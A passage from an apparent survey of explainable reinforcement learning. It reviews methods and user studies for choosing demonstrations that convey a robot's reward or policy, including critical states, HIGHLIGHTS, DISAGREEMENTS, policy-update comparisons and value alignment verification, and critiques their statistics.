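None of the 35 papers that Booth and colleagues reviewed followed this sequence. Huang and colleagues, for example, showed one car's driving style in many traffic scenes, which is generalization without any contrast beforehand. A passenger who had first watched an aggressive car and a timid one in the same merge might have known better what to look for. (A later section covers examples chosen to compare two policies.)

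Booth and colleagues also draw on Analogical Transfer Theory, which holds that people learn by lining up a new case with a familiar one. People are bad at recalling a suitable case from memory, so it helps to show both cases side by side and keep them as similar as possible. The 2021 study similarly used uncluttered maps and changed as little as possible between demonstrations. But the evidence for both theories comes mostly from classrooms. Booth and colleagues ran no experiment with robots, and they point out that a designer still has to use trial and error to find which aspects to vary.

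The corrections in the closed-loop lesson already provide some contrast by showing a person's wrong route next to the right one on the same map. Narayan went further and gave people a wrong route to correct, based on the mistakes people made most often in Lee and colleagues' study. When no single route accounted for most of the mistakes, Narayan grouped mistakes that the same false belief would produce, such as the belief that mud is less than twice as bad as a step.

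Narayan's study used the partial loop with 39 people in three groups. One group predicted the robot's route in each test, another also explained their predictions in writing, and the third explained what was wrong with an incorrect route before drawing and explaining the right one. In classrooms, the benefit of studying mistakes often appears only after a delay, so the study included a second test 24 to 36 hours later, which 30 of the participants took.

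The groups didn't differ significantly in either test. From the first test to the second, the average number of correct routes rose in both groups that gave explanations and fell in the group that didn't, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.59). Narayan interprets it as a sign of better retention, but with only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, it could easily be chance.

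The written explanations are more useful because they help show whether people infer a reward or copy. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly wrote about features and their costs, and only 2 mostly referred to earlier examples. Those 15 also did better on the tests than most of the others. In the 2021 studies, two coders likewise classed more than half of the participants' optional comments as inference and less than a fifth as copying. Comments about inference were much more common among people who had seen five demonstrations per task than among those who had seen two or three. People may need several examples before they stop copying and start weighing features. But the 2021 tutorials had explained that a weighted set of features determined the reward, which may have encouraged people to think that way.

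Narayan also noticed in pilot sessions that people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. This fits the low ratings for SCOT's demonstrations. If people find contradiction unhelpful even when they learn from it, a designer can't choose examples by asking them which ones taught them the most.

### Teaching a group

A robot that joins a team may have to teach several people with the same demonstrations. Because they learn at different speeds, they soon expect different things, and the robot has to choose whose expectations to contradict. In *Understanding Robot Minds*, Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024) compared four options in simulation: the beliefs of the person who knows least, those of the person who knows most, the team's common belief (only what fits every member's answers), and its joint belief (whatever fits at least one member's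 answers).

For example, suppose three people predict the delivery robot's route where avoiding the mud takes two extra steps. Two predict that it will go around the mud, and one predicts that it will go through. The joint belief allows any penalty, because every penalty fits at least one person's answer. The common belief would allow only a penalty of exactly two steps, the only one that fits all three answers. When answers conflict like this, the method drops the minority's answer from the common belief, so it selects the next demonstration without considering the person who most needs it. But it still waits until everyone has learned the current constraint before moving on.

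Jayaraman and colleagues simulated 300 teams of three, with different mixes of novices and proficient learners. A novice placed about 70% of their belief on the correct side of a new constraint and a proficient learner about 81%, and both improved with feedback. These figures came from human data in Lee and colleagues' research, but the simulation had no human participants.

Teaching a team together took an average of 7.67 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback, compared with 17.13 for teaching its members one after another. The final level of knowledge was similar (0.64 and 0.59). Group teaching saves the robot time, but if the 17.13 rounds are the total for all three members, each person needed an average of fewer than six alone and sits through about two more in a group.

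The teacher's choice of beliefs made no significant difference overall. But teams of novices ended up knowing more when the teacher focused on one member's beliefs, and teams of proficient learners did better when it used the common or joint belief. A robot would therefore have to find out how quickly people learn before choosing a strategy. The simulated learners also never talked to each other, whereas in a real team, someone who understood the robot's detour could explain it to the others.

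## Critical states: showing the moments where the choice of action matters most

A robot needs a model of what people expect to choose examples that contradict their expectations, but it can also choose examples using only its own policy and Q-values. The usual approach is to find critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome, and show what the robot does there. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway. When no other vehicles are nearby, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up or slows down a little, but if the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to slow down at once.

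*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* traces this idea of a state's importance to work by Clouse in 1996. Of the 29 works on policy summaries that the survey lists, 13 select sequences of behavior and 8 select critical states. Most researchers who use critical states want people to judge how competent a robot is and when to step in. Examples chosen for that purpose may not help people infer the robot's reward function.

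### Three measures that disagree

Researchers have measured how critical a state is in three main ways:

- **Entropy** is −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. It is low when the robot strongly prefers one or a few actions, so a low value marks a critical state.
- **Best minus average** is the highest Q-value in the state minus the mean of all of them. This is how much reward the robot would lose, on average, by choosing one action at random.
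- **Best minus worst** is the highest Q-value minus the lowest, or the loss from the worst possible mistake.

Huang and colleagues use entropy and best minus average, while *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses best minus worst. These measures can rank the same states differently. Suppose one state's four actions have Q-values of 10, 9, 9 and −10, as on a road beside a ditch, where only steering into the ditch is disastrous. In another state, the Q-values are 10, 2, 2 and 2, as at a junction where only one exit leads to the destination. The entropies in the table assume that the robot picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q-value).

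| Measure | Ditch (10, 9, 9, −10) | Junction (10, 2, 2, 2) | More critical state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 20 | 8 | Ditch |
| Best minus average | 5.5 | 6 | Junction |
| Entropy | 0.98 | 0.01 | Junction |
| Best minus second best | 1 | 8 | Junction |

Subtracting the value of the worst action from the value of the best works poorly on a highway, because a car can always swerve into the barrier and so almost every moment of the drive would count as critical. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one.

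The best-minus-average score depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If the designer replaces the swerve into the ditch with three slightly different swerves, each with a Q-value of −10, the score beside the ditch rises from 5.5 to 10.3 and exceeds the junction's score, even though the road is the same.

Entropy is of little use for a robot that always takes its favorite action, because its entropy is zero everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their robots with an algorithm that rewards randomness as well as performance:

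maximize E[ Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) + α × entropy in sₜ) ]

where α sets how much randomness is worth. A robot trained this way acts randomly where its choice has little effect and deliberately where it has a lot. Even so, they found Q-values more reliable in practice, because a robot can learn to collect the bonus for randomness through quirks of the environment. If a simulator treats every steering command beyond some limit as the same command, for instance, a robot can vary its commands without changing what the car does.

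The table's last measure comes from *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020). Best minus worst had worked in a version of Pacman with four actions but not in the Atari version, which has nine. Some of the agents rarely tried certain actions, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. Best minus second best avoids this problem, but it can miss critical states when two actions have the same effect, as "left" and "up-left" do in many states of the Atari game. If both save Pacman from a ghost, their Q-values should be nearly equal, so the state scores close to zero even though Pacman's survival depends on the choice of action.

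### Selecting clips with HIGHLIGHTS

A single frame of a game often means little by itself, so HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary out of short clips. It selects them while the agent plays:

1. It computes the best-minus-worst score of each state that the agent reaches.
2. If the summary isn't full, or the score is higher than the lowest one in it, the algorithm adds a clip around this state. A full summary loses its lowest-scoring clip.
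3. It then ignores the next 50 states so that the clips don't overlap.

In the studies, a summary contained five clips from 50 simulated games. Each clip showed 40 states, including 10 after the important one. Selecting clips during play saves memory and computing time, but combined with the pause in step 3, it can make the algorithm miss a more important state. If a ghost is closing in on Pacman, for example, the algorithm may add an early moment of the chase and then ignore the most dangerous one a few steps later. Huber and colleagues avoided this by recording 10,000 steps of play first and then ranking all the states.

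The most critical states in a game are often alike, so a summary could consist of five narrow escapes from ghosts. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the lowest-scoring one. Suppose the summary contains an escape with a score of 90 and a clip of Pacman eating a power pellet with a score of 40. The original rule would replace the pellet clip with another escape that scores 60. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new escape with the first one and leave it out because its score is lower.

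This only preserves variety that is already in the summary. If a full summary contains only escapes with high scores, the first power pellet example is added only if it scores higher than the escape it most resembles, however different the two are.

### Choosing the better Pacman player

Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play for them. They earned a bonus whenever they picked the better agent.

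In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips, and the first clips from each agent's play. The first clips stood in for watching an agent until time runs out. The odds of picking the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. Someone who would be right 60% of the time with random clips would be right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

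The larger ratio is partly due to the first clips misleading people. They showed the best agent taking risks early in the game, which people mistook for bad play. Random clips are a fairer comparison, and against them HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

A second experiment, with another 48 people, replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips. Diversity made a significant difference only in the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, where it multiplied the odds by 4.2.

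People often explained that choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. Everyone probably saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of that agent, so this one lucky clip may account for much of the advantage. The benefit over random clips is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people don't know what a short summary has left out.

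The three agents had the same reward function and differed only in how well they played. These experiments therefore show that critical states help people judge skill, but they don't test whether people can infer an objective.

### Deciding when to take over from a car

Huang and colleagues wanted people to know when to take control from a robot. They divide the states a supervisor may encounter into three cases. If the person doesn't consider a state critical, there is no reason to step in. If both the person and the robot treat it as critical, the person has already seen and approved what the robot does in such states. If only the person considers it critical, the robot isn't accounting for the stakes, and the person should take over immediately.

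They tested the idea on two neural-network policies for steering a car past slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. The crash rates were similar, partly because some crashes were unavoidable, but the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle.

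For each policy, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps and kept the 1,000 most critical states, measured by the value of the best action minus the average value of all actions. They sorted these into ten clusters and showed people the most critical state in each. Clustering provides variety without the handwritten list of strategies that coverage required in the 2017 study. However, the clusters depend on how the policy's own network represents the states. If the network represents a pedestrian and a lamppost similarly, both may end up in the same cluster, and people would see only one of them.

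Sixty people learned about both policies from either critical states, randomly selected states, or a minute of continuous driving. They then looked at nine traffic scenes, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy. People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). In the other two groups, the difference was not significant.

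This is the best evidence that critical states help people tell a good robot from a slightly worse one, but it has two weaknesses. First, the main test has 777 residual degrees of freedom, which means it treated the 840 answers (60 people, seven scenes, two policies) as nearly independent. It accounted for some people being more cautious overall but not for some reacting more strongly to the difference between the policies, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. Second, the corresponding effect was weak (p = 0.1) when people rated how much they trusted each policy.

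People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take control in general, even from the worse policy, which failed in two of the seven critical scenes. Seeing the right action in ten difficult moments may therefore help people rank two robots more accurately but still leave them too trusting of the worse one.

### What a robot's own Q-values leave out

A robot can't rank a situation as critical if it hasn't learned to recognize the danger. Suppose a car has learned to stop for pedestrians only at crosswalks. When someone steps into the road elsewhere, the car assigns nearly the same Q-value to braking and to driving on, so the summary leaves out the situation its passengers most need to know about. Amir and Amir raise this problem and suggest combining the Q-values of several agents, which would help only if some of the agents had learned what the others had missed.

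People may not notice when a summary leaves out a critical state. Huang and colleagues tested this in the video game Pong, where a paddle has to hit a ball. They showed 72 people hand-made sets of critical states, each with at most one error, or told them only that the policy won 95% of its games. When a set showed the paddle moving the wrong way, people's trust fell sharply (p < 0.0001). When a set left out the critical state in which the ball comes from above, trust was no lower than for a correct set.

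People who saw either an incomplete set or one with a needless critical state tended to take control somewhat more often, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pong is also so simple that people may have assumed the policy could handle the missing case. Noticing a gap should be harder in traffic, where a passenger would have to compare ten pictures with everything that can happen on a road. Huang and colleagues consider this burden on the user the main drawback of their method.

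Even a competent robot can only select examples from the states it visits. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that always starts in the top-left room of a building and has learned an efficient route to its goal. Because it never enters the top-right room, examples of its usual behavior can't show what it would do there.

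One method moves the agent to an unfamiliar state before recording it. The method pauses the agent at a random point on its route, lets a separate exploration policy steer it for a fixed number of steps, and then gives control back to the agent. This produces states the agent could really reach, whereas placing it at random might put it in impossible ones.

In an online study, each participant watched ten clips that were either random, critical (chosen by lowest entropy), or recorded after exploration. Participants were then tested on the agent starting in a different room, where it performed badly. One task was to pick the agent's real behavior from three possible continuations, and the other was to predict whether it would succeed. Participants who had watched the exploration clips scored better than the other two groups in only one of the tasks. This result is modest because the researchers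 had programmed the exploration by hand to cover all reachable states evenly. Several members of both research groups later worked together on Watkins, Huang and colleagues' *Explaining robot policies* (2021), which again proposes showing people examples of a robot's behavior.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, which introduced the sampling-based teacher described earlier, adds that measuring criticality by entropy or Q-value gaps ignores what the person already believes. For example, stopping at a red light is critical for any car, but a passenger who already expects the car to stop learns little from seeing it.

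### Why a critical state can say little about the reward

A car that brakes for a pedestrian may have a large penalty for hurting people, or a penalty for hitting anything at all. The passenger sees the right action in either case. (Reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into the parts that come from different rewards, addresses this more directly.)

The delivery robot, with its penalties of 3 for entering mud and 1 for each step, shows that selecting for large gaps can even work against a teacher. Consider three maps, each with a straight route through mud and a detour around it:

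| Map | Robot's choice | Gap in reward | What an observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches of mud, detour of two extra steps | Detour | 28 | Mud is at least 0.2 times as bad as a step |
| One patch, detour of two extra steps | Detour | 1 | Mud is at least 2 times as bad |
| One patch, detour of four extra steps | Through the mud | 1 | Mud is at most 4 times as bad |

The first map scores highest on every measure of criticality, but almost any dislike of mud would explain the detour there. The other two maps, which earlier supplied the bounds of two and four steps, score far lower. An observer learns most about the weights from choices between nearly equal options, where little is at stake.

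Some critical states are still informative. The road beside the ditch has a high best-minus-worst score and also includes a close choice between actions worth 10 and 9. Best minus second best is the least suitable measure for teaching a reward function because it excludes these close choices.

### Saliency maps and agents with different goals

Huber and colleagues ran the most relevant test with people, because their three Pacman agents had different reward functions. One earned the normal score, another earned rewards only for eating power pellets, and the third received an extra penalty when ghosts caught it. They also studied whether people understand an agent better when they can see what it is paying attention to.

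Huber and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's decision. Their technique starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backward through the network, dividing credit for that value among the neurons that produced it. Suppose a neuron has a credit of 6, and three inputs contributed to it in the proportions 3, 2 and 1. The standard rule gives the inputs credits of 3, 2 and 1. In part of the network, they instead gave all 6 to the largest contributor, which produces a more focused map.

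In one study, 134 people in four groups watched random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps. For each agent, they selected up to three of six objects that they thought mattered most to its strategy, gaining a point for each right object and losing one for each wrong one. They also picked the better player in each of three pairs of agents. Random guessing would get 1.5 pairs right on average.

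| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for objects (all agents) | Correct choices out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 1.95 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 2.13 |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips led to significantly better scores for objects, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). People who saw these clips also named the agents' specific goals more often. The researchers made ten random summaries, so the difference can't be due to a single unusually bad one, which might explain the difference in the 2017 driving study.

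People can therefore learn something about an objective from critical states. The participants learned which objects the agents cared about, but nobody asked them how the agents would trade one object against another. Critical states may be more useful for conveying the features, which most other methods assume people already know. A lesson could start with critical states and then move on to close choices.

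Saliency maps didn't significantly improve either score, although people who saw them with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips described the agents' strategies slightly better in writing (p = 0.088). With random clips, the maps may have done harm, since the score for objects fell by half. The researchers tested only for an improvement, but their p-value of 0.965 implies one of about 0.035 for a decline.

Most participants never mentioned the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot sessions, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. The maps also hardly depended on which action the agent had chosen, so they couldn't show why it chose one action over another.

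### Other kinds of interesting moment

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for more than large gaps in Q-values. They select clips from an agent's history using four kinds of information:

- **Frequency** identifies situations that the agent meets very often or very rarely.
- **Certainty** identifies situations where the agent nearly always takes the same action, or where its actions vary widely.
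- **Value** identifies local maxima, which are at least as good as any state that can follow them, and local minima, which are at least as bad.
- **Sequences** show the agent's most likely path from a local minimum to a local maximum.

One study tested these examples on 82 people using the game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river to reach a lily pad. One agent played well. Another could see cars from far away, which made it too cautious. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for drowning instead of the usual 200, while a lily pad was worth only 5,000. Participants, who believed that the players were human, judged where each one spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was.

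No kind of summary worked for every agent. People who saw only low points underrated the best player, and those who saw only high points or confident moves also misjudged the agents' abilities. Summaries that mixed frequent and rare situations were among the most accurate. A single sequence from a low point to a high point helped people compare the agents and left them the most confident. Showing one clip of every kind did badly and left them the least confident, which suggests that more variety isn't always better if viewers can't tell why they are seeing each clip.

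The agent that feared water is the most interesting here because its problem was its reward function. It crossed the road but never jumped onto a log. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that its behavior was too monotonous for any summary to explain.

The study can't really support that conclusion, because its scoring penalized people who understood this agent. The researchers measured the need for practice by how often an agent died in each area. This agent never jumped, so it never drowned, and the researchers scored the correct answer, "the river", as wrong. The agent also stayed on the first level and lost all three lives in every game, so these results had no spread. The researchers compared people's ratings with the spread of the results, and when there is none, their measure shows almost the largest possible error whatever people answer.

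### Ranking whole trajectories

More recent research scores entire trajectories instead of single moments. F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the best-minus-worst score of each state by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, and average the result over the trajectory:

importance = average of (max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)) × |V(s) / V(goal)|

Here V(s) is the total reward that the agent expects from state *s* onward. The method then takes the best of the top-ranked trajectories and tests it against alternatives. At each step, it makes the agent take a different action from the original, then lets the agent continue as usual. If all the alternatives turn out worse, a viewer can see why the agent chose its path.

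F and colleagues applied this to good and bad trajectories from throughout an agent's training. In a simulated moon landing, the five top-ranked trajectories earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The five with the highest best-minus-worst scores earned 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the two sets differed by only 1.2 steps (68.8 compared with 70). The formula as printed seems unsuited to Acrobot, because every step has a reward of −1, which makes the ratio |V(s) / V(goal)| larger when the agent is farther from its goal.

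The method finds successful trajectories, which aren't necessarily informative, and a summary of an agent's best attempts has the fault that Sequeira and Gervasio warned about. F and colleagues did not test the method with people. They acknowledge that their ranking offers less insight into a fully trained agent, because most of its trajectories are nearly equally good, and they suggest going back to the few most critical states within one trajectory.

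However clips are selected, viewers still have to work out what they have in common. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) use a language model to do this. They record 50 episodes of an agent's behavior, turn every observation and action into text, and prompt the model to summarize the agent's policy. One summary described an agent that turns toward the nearest key or door as soon as it sees one. In a user study, people preferred these written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and were at least as good at identifying agents from them. The model processes many more episodes than a person could watch, so its summaries can include how often something happens, which five clips can't show. The summaries can also describe patterns that aren't there, although they largely agreed with summaries written by six experts.

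## Examples chosen to compare two policies or to test a robot against a person's own values

The methods described so far select examples from one robot at a time, even when people then use the examples to compare robots, as in the Pacman studies. The examples that best convey a single robot's objective may not show where two robots would act differently, which someone choosing between two delivery robots needs to know. They also may not show whether a robot makes the same trade-offs a person would, which that person needs to know before letting it into the house.

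### One set of maps, three questions

Suppose one patch of mud is as bad as 3 steps for robot A and as bad as 5 for robot B. Their owner, who has to clean the floor, thinks it is as bad as 7. The table gives the best route under each view when one patch lies in the way.

| Extra steps to avoid the mud | Robot A | Robot B | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Around | Around | Around |
| 4 | Through | Around | Around |
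| 6 | Through | Through | Around |
| 8 | Through | Through | Through |

A teacher would show someone robot A's objective with the two-step and four-step maps, which place its mud penalty between 2 and 4 steps. Only the four-step map shows how A and B differ. An owner checking whether a robot shares their values needs the six-step and eight-step maps, since only a penalty between 6 and 8 steps gives the right route on both. A and B both take the wrong route on the six-step map. An owner who had seen only the four-step map would correctly prefer B, but might wrongly conclude that B has the same mud penalty as they do.

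An operator who has to decide when to stop an agent and take over needs different examples. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) proposes three ways of scoring examples for this purpose, although its user results are preliminary.

### Summaries of disagreements

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) explains why separate summaries are a poor way to compare two agents. HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent by showing the states that matter most to it. Two good agents often have the same important states and act the same way in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents act differently almost everywhere else. If the summaries differ, they show different situations, and a viewer can't tell what each agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

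Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs both agents in one simulator:

1. One agent, the Leader, plays. In every state, the program looks up what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do.
2. If the two actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for a few steps while the program records where it goes.
3. The program returns the game to the state where they disagreed, and the Leader continues.
4. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.
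5. The program ranks the disagreements and keeps the top five for each Leader, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

Many disagreements don't matter. One car may pass a truck on the left and another on the right, and a moment later both are in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank a disagreement by where it leads:

importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here s_L and s_D are the last states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach. V(s) is the sum of the two agents' valuations of state s, with each agent's Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

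Adding the agents' valuations can cancel out their disagreement. Suppose the agents value the Leader's last state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the Disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.2. The importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2, and both agents agree that the Disagreer ended up worse off. Now suppose each agent values its own last state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3. Both sums are 1.2, so the importance is zero. The formula is therefore good for finding mistakes but misses pure conflicts of values, which are what someone comparing two objectives most needs to see.

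The user studies fit this pattern. In the first, 74 people compared three agents playing Frogger. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent that saw less of the traffic averaged 55,000, and an agent with half the training averaged 50,000. People picked the better player significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS in all three pairings (p < 0.0001 for the two that included the expert, and p = 0.018 for the third).

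The size of the advantage is uncertain. The expert's HIGHLIGHTS summary contained a clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs, which people took for indecision. That clip may account for much of the difference in both pairings with the expert. In the remaining pairing, one agent led by only 10% over ten games, so it is somewhat uncertain which agent was better.

The second study tested objectives more directly, by having forty-five people compare cars with different reward functions and judge which car gave more priority to a given trait. One car's reward favored speed and a clear road ahead, another's favored distance from all nearby cars, and a third's favored speed and the right-hand lane. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips showed the distance-keeping car only in the right-hand lane.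 For the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did slightly worse on one question. So there is decent evidence that showing disagreements helps people identify the more skillful agent, but little evidence that it helps them tell two objectives apart.

### Judging whether a correction helped

A person who corrects a robot must likewise compare the robot before and after the correction. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied how well people do this. Their agent moved around a grid with colored balls and lava. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green ball 2, a red ball −2, lava −3 and each step −0.1. Participants knew these values. The researchers had trained six policies with different reward weights, so some scored higher than others under these values.

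Each participant went through five rounds:

1. They watched the agent on one board and marked what it should have done instead.
2. The program looked at policies similar to the current one and picked the one that agreed with most of the participant's corrections so far.
3. The participant saw the old and new policies side by side and accepted or rejected the update. The researchers had warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

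The groups differed in which board they saw in step 3. One group saw the board on which they had given their corrections, and another saw a board picked at random from a set of 18. A third saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call salient contrast. The control group saw no demonstration and got every update automatically. The researchers recruited 308 people and analyzed data from 280, with 62 to 76 in each group.

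People who saw the contrast board were the most accurate at judging which policy was better across all 18 boards. They did better than those who saw the same board again (p = 0.003) or a random one (p < 0.0001). These tests seem to treat repeated judgments by one person as independent, so they overstate the certainty somewhat.

The difference was largest for harmful updates. People who saw the contrast board judged 72.7% of them correctly, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again (p = 0.0002). The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. The reported statistics imply 56 correct judgments out of 77 and 29 out of 69, so the gap is large but the amount of data is modest.

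One reason is that an update can fix the behavior a person complained about but make other behavior worse. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board with the corrections, but only 65% improved it on average. At least a quarter of the updates that didn't help overall must therefore have helped on that board. People judged that one board more accurately when they saw it again. When an update had helped there, 89.8% of people who saw the same board recognized this, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the contrast board.

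The contrast group's better judgments led to better final agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random group and 8.11 for the control group. At the end, participants chose whether to play for a bonus themselves or let their agent play. The contrast group was the only one in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006), so this group's trust seems to have matched the agent's quality.

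Participants didn't notice this benefit. Satisfaction was about the same in the three groups that saw demonstrations, and people who saw the same board again gave the highest ratings of their own understanding of how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06, compared with 4.55 for the contrast board). The closed-loop lessons described earlier also helped people without raising their ratings.

This method would be hard to use on a real robot because the program found the contrast board by scoring both policies with the true reward, which a robot that needs correcting doesn't know. The robot could use its own estimate, but if a correction has distorted that estimate, it may miss the board that would reveal the damage. Choosing boards where the two policies behave differently would avoid this problem, though Solomon and colleagues did not test it. A single board with a large difference can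 also mislead. An update that gains half a point on each of 17 boards and loses six points on the last is an improvement overall, but the contrast board shows the loss.

### A driving test for values

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) is about testing a robot rather than teaching it. The tester shows the robot a situation and asks for the answer, which a teacher would supply. The paper compares this to a driving test, in which the examiner asks a few well-chosen questions and doesn't need to learn everything about how the candidate thinks. A robot counts as aligned with a person if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function.

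The test comes from the person's reward, so the same questions work for any robot. For every state, the program compares each action *a* that is best for the person with each action *b* that is worse. The robot's weights w′ pass if

w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for all of these comparisons. As in SCOT, a linear program then removes the redundant ones. These are nearly the inequalities that define an equivalence class, but the strict sign leaves out the boundary. It therefore excludes the robot that considers mud exactly as bad as six steps and might go either way on the owner's six-step map. This also repairs the flaw in Brown and Niekum's earlier claim about zero loss.

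For the owner in the table, the whole test is whether the robot's mud penalty is more than 6 steps and less than 8. Brown and colleagues prove that such a test can certify a robot if it acts optimally for some weighted sum of the same features that the person uses. The tester can get the answers in several ways:

- If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough.
- If it can report the reward of individual states, the tester needs at most as many questions as there are features.
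- If it can only say which of two routes it prefers, the tester chooses pairs of routes that together imply all the inequalities.

In one example, a robot on an island has to reach a goal worth 50, with a penalty of 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for water. Two questions about pairs of routes are enough to certify any such robot. One tests whether it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and the other tests whether it prefers ordinary squares to water.

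A tester can't certify a robot if they can only watch what it does and can't assume that it maximizes any reward. A robot that has a 90% chance of picking the right action each time would have a 35% chance of passing a ten-question test, and no finite number of questions brings this chance to zero. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing the states in which to check the robot's action. Tests built from SCOT's demonstrations caught nearly all misaligned robots in random grids. Tests built from critical states needed many more questions, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complex.

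Most people can't write down their reward function, so in a driving simulation, a program built a test of a robot's values from a simulated person's choices between pairs of routes. It kept the informative questions and dropped pairs where the routes were almost equally good, because a robot can get those wrong and still drive acceptably. The best tests were completely accurate, and one of them needed only 6 of the 100 original questions.

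With real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of reward functions chosen so that about half were aligned. This figure is rough because the researchers decided whether each reward function was truly aligned by looking at one route it produced and judging whether it seemed reasonable, a procedure they call unjustified.

### When the robot and the person use different features

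The guarantee depends on the owner's values and the robot's objective using the same features. Suppose the owner also minds the robot driving over a rug, but the test covers only mud and steps. A robot whose mud penalty is 7 would pass the test but might then drive straight over the rug. A robot whose objective also rewards visiting a charging station could pass both mud questions, because neither map had a station, and later make long detours to reach one. Asking more questions about mud wouldn't reveal either problem.

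Brown and colleagues reply that newer robots can detect when their features don't explain a person's input, and can then ask about what is missing. They also expect a test with approximate features to be useful. Both points are reasonable, but neither restores the guarantee.

Another of their theorems doesn't use features. It requires a tester who can build any environment, including one where an action sends the robot to the best or the worst state at random. If the person's rewards are rescaled so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1, some other state might have a reward of 0.6. In one test environment, the robot can stay in that state forever or accept a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst. In a second, the chance of the best state is 65%. A robot that stays in the first environment and gambles in the second must value the state between 0.55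 and 0.65.

If the robot chooses correctly in every state, the tester can bound how much reward the person would lose in any environment with the same states. Checking a known reward this way takes only two environments, regardless of the number of states, whereas Amin and Singh's method for discovering an unknown reward needs more environments as the number of states grows. But the tester has to inspect the robot's choice in every state of both environments, and nobody can build such gambles in a real house.

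### Who should choose the examples

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets the person choose the examples, whereas a program picks them in the methods above. Its 34 participants taught an agent to drive a race car, half of them with demonstrations alone and half with spoken-style instructions as well. To see what the agent had learned, participants had to test it at least four times but could run as many tests as they liked, starting it at any position, angle and speed on the track.

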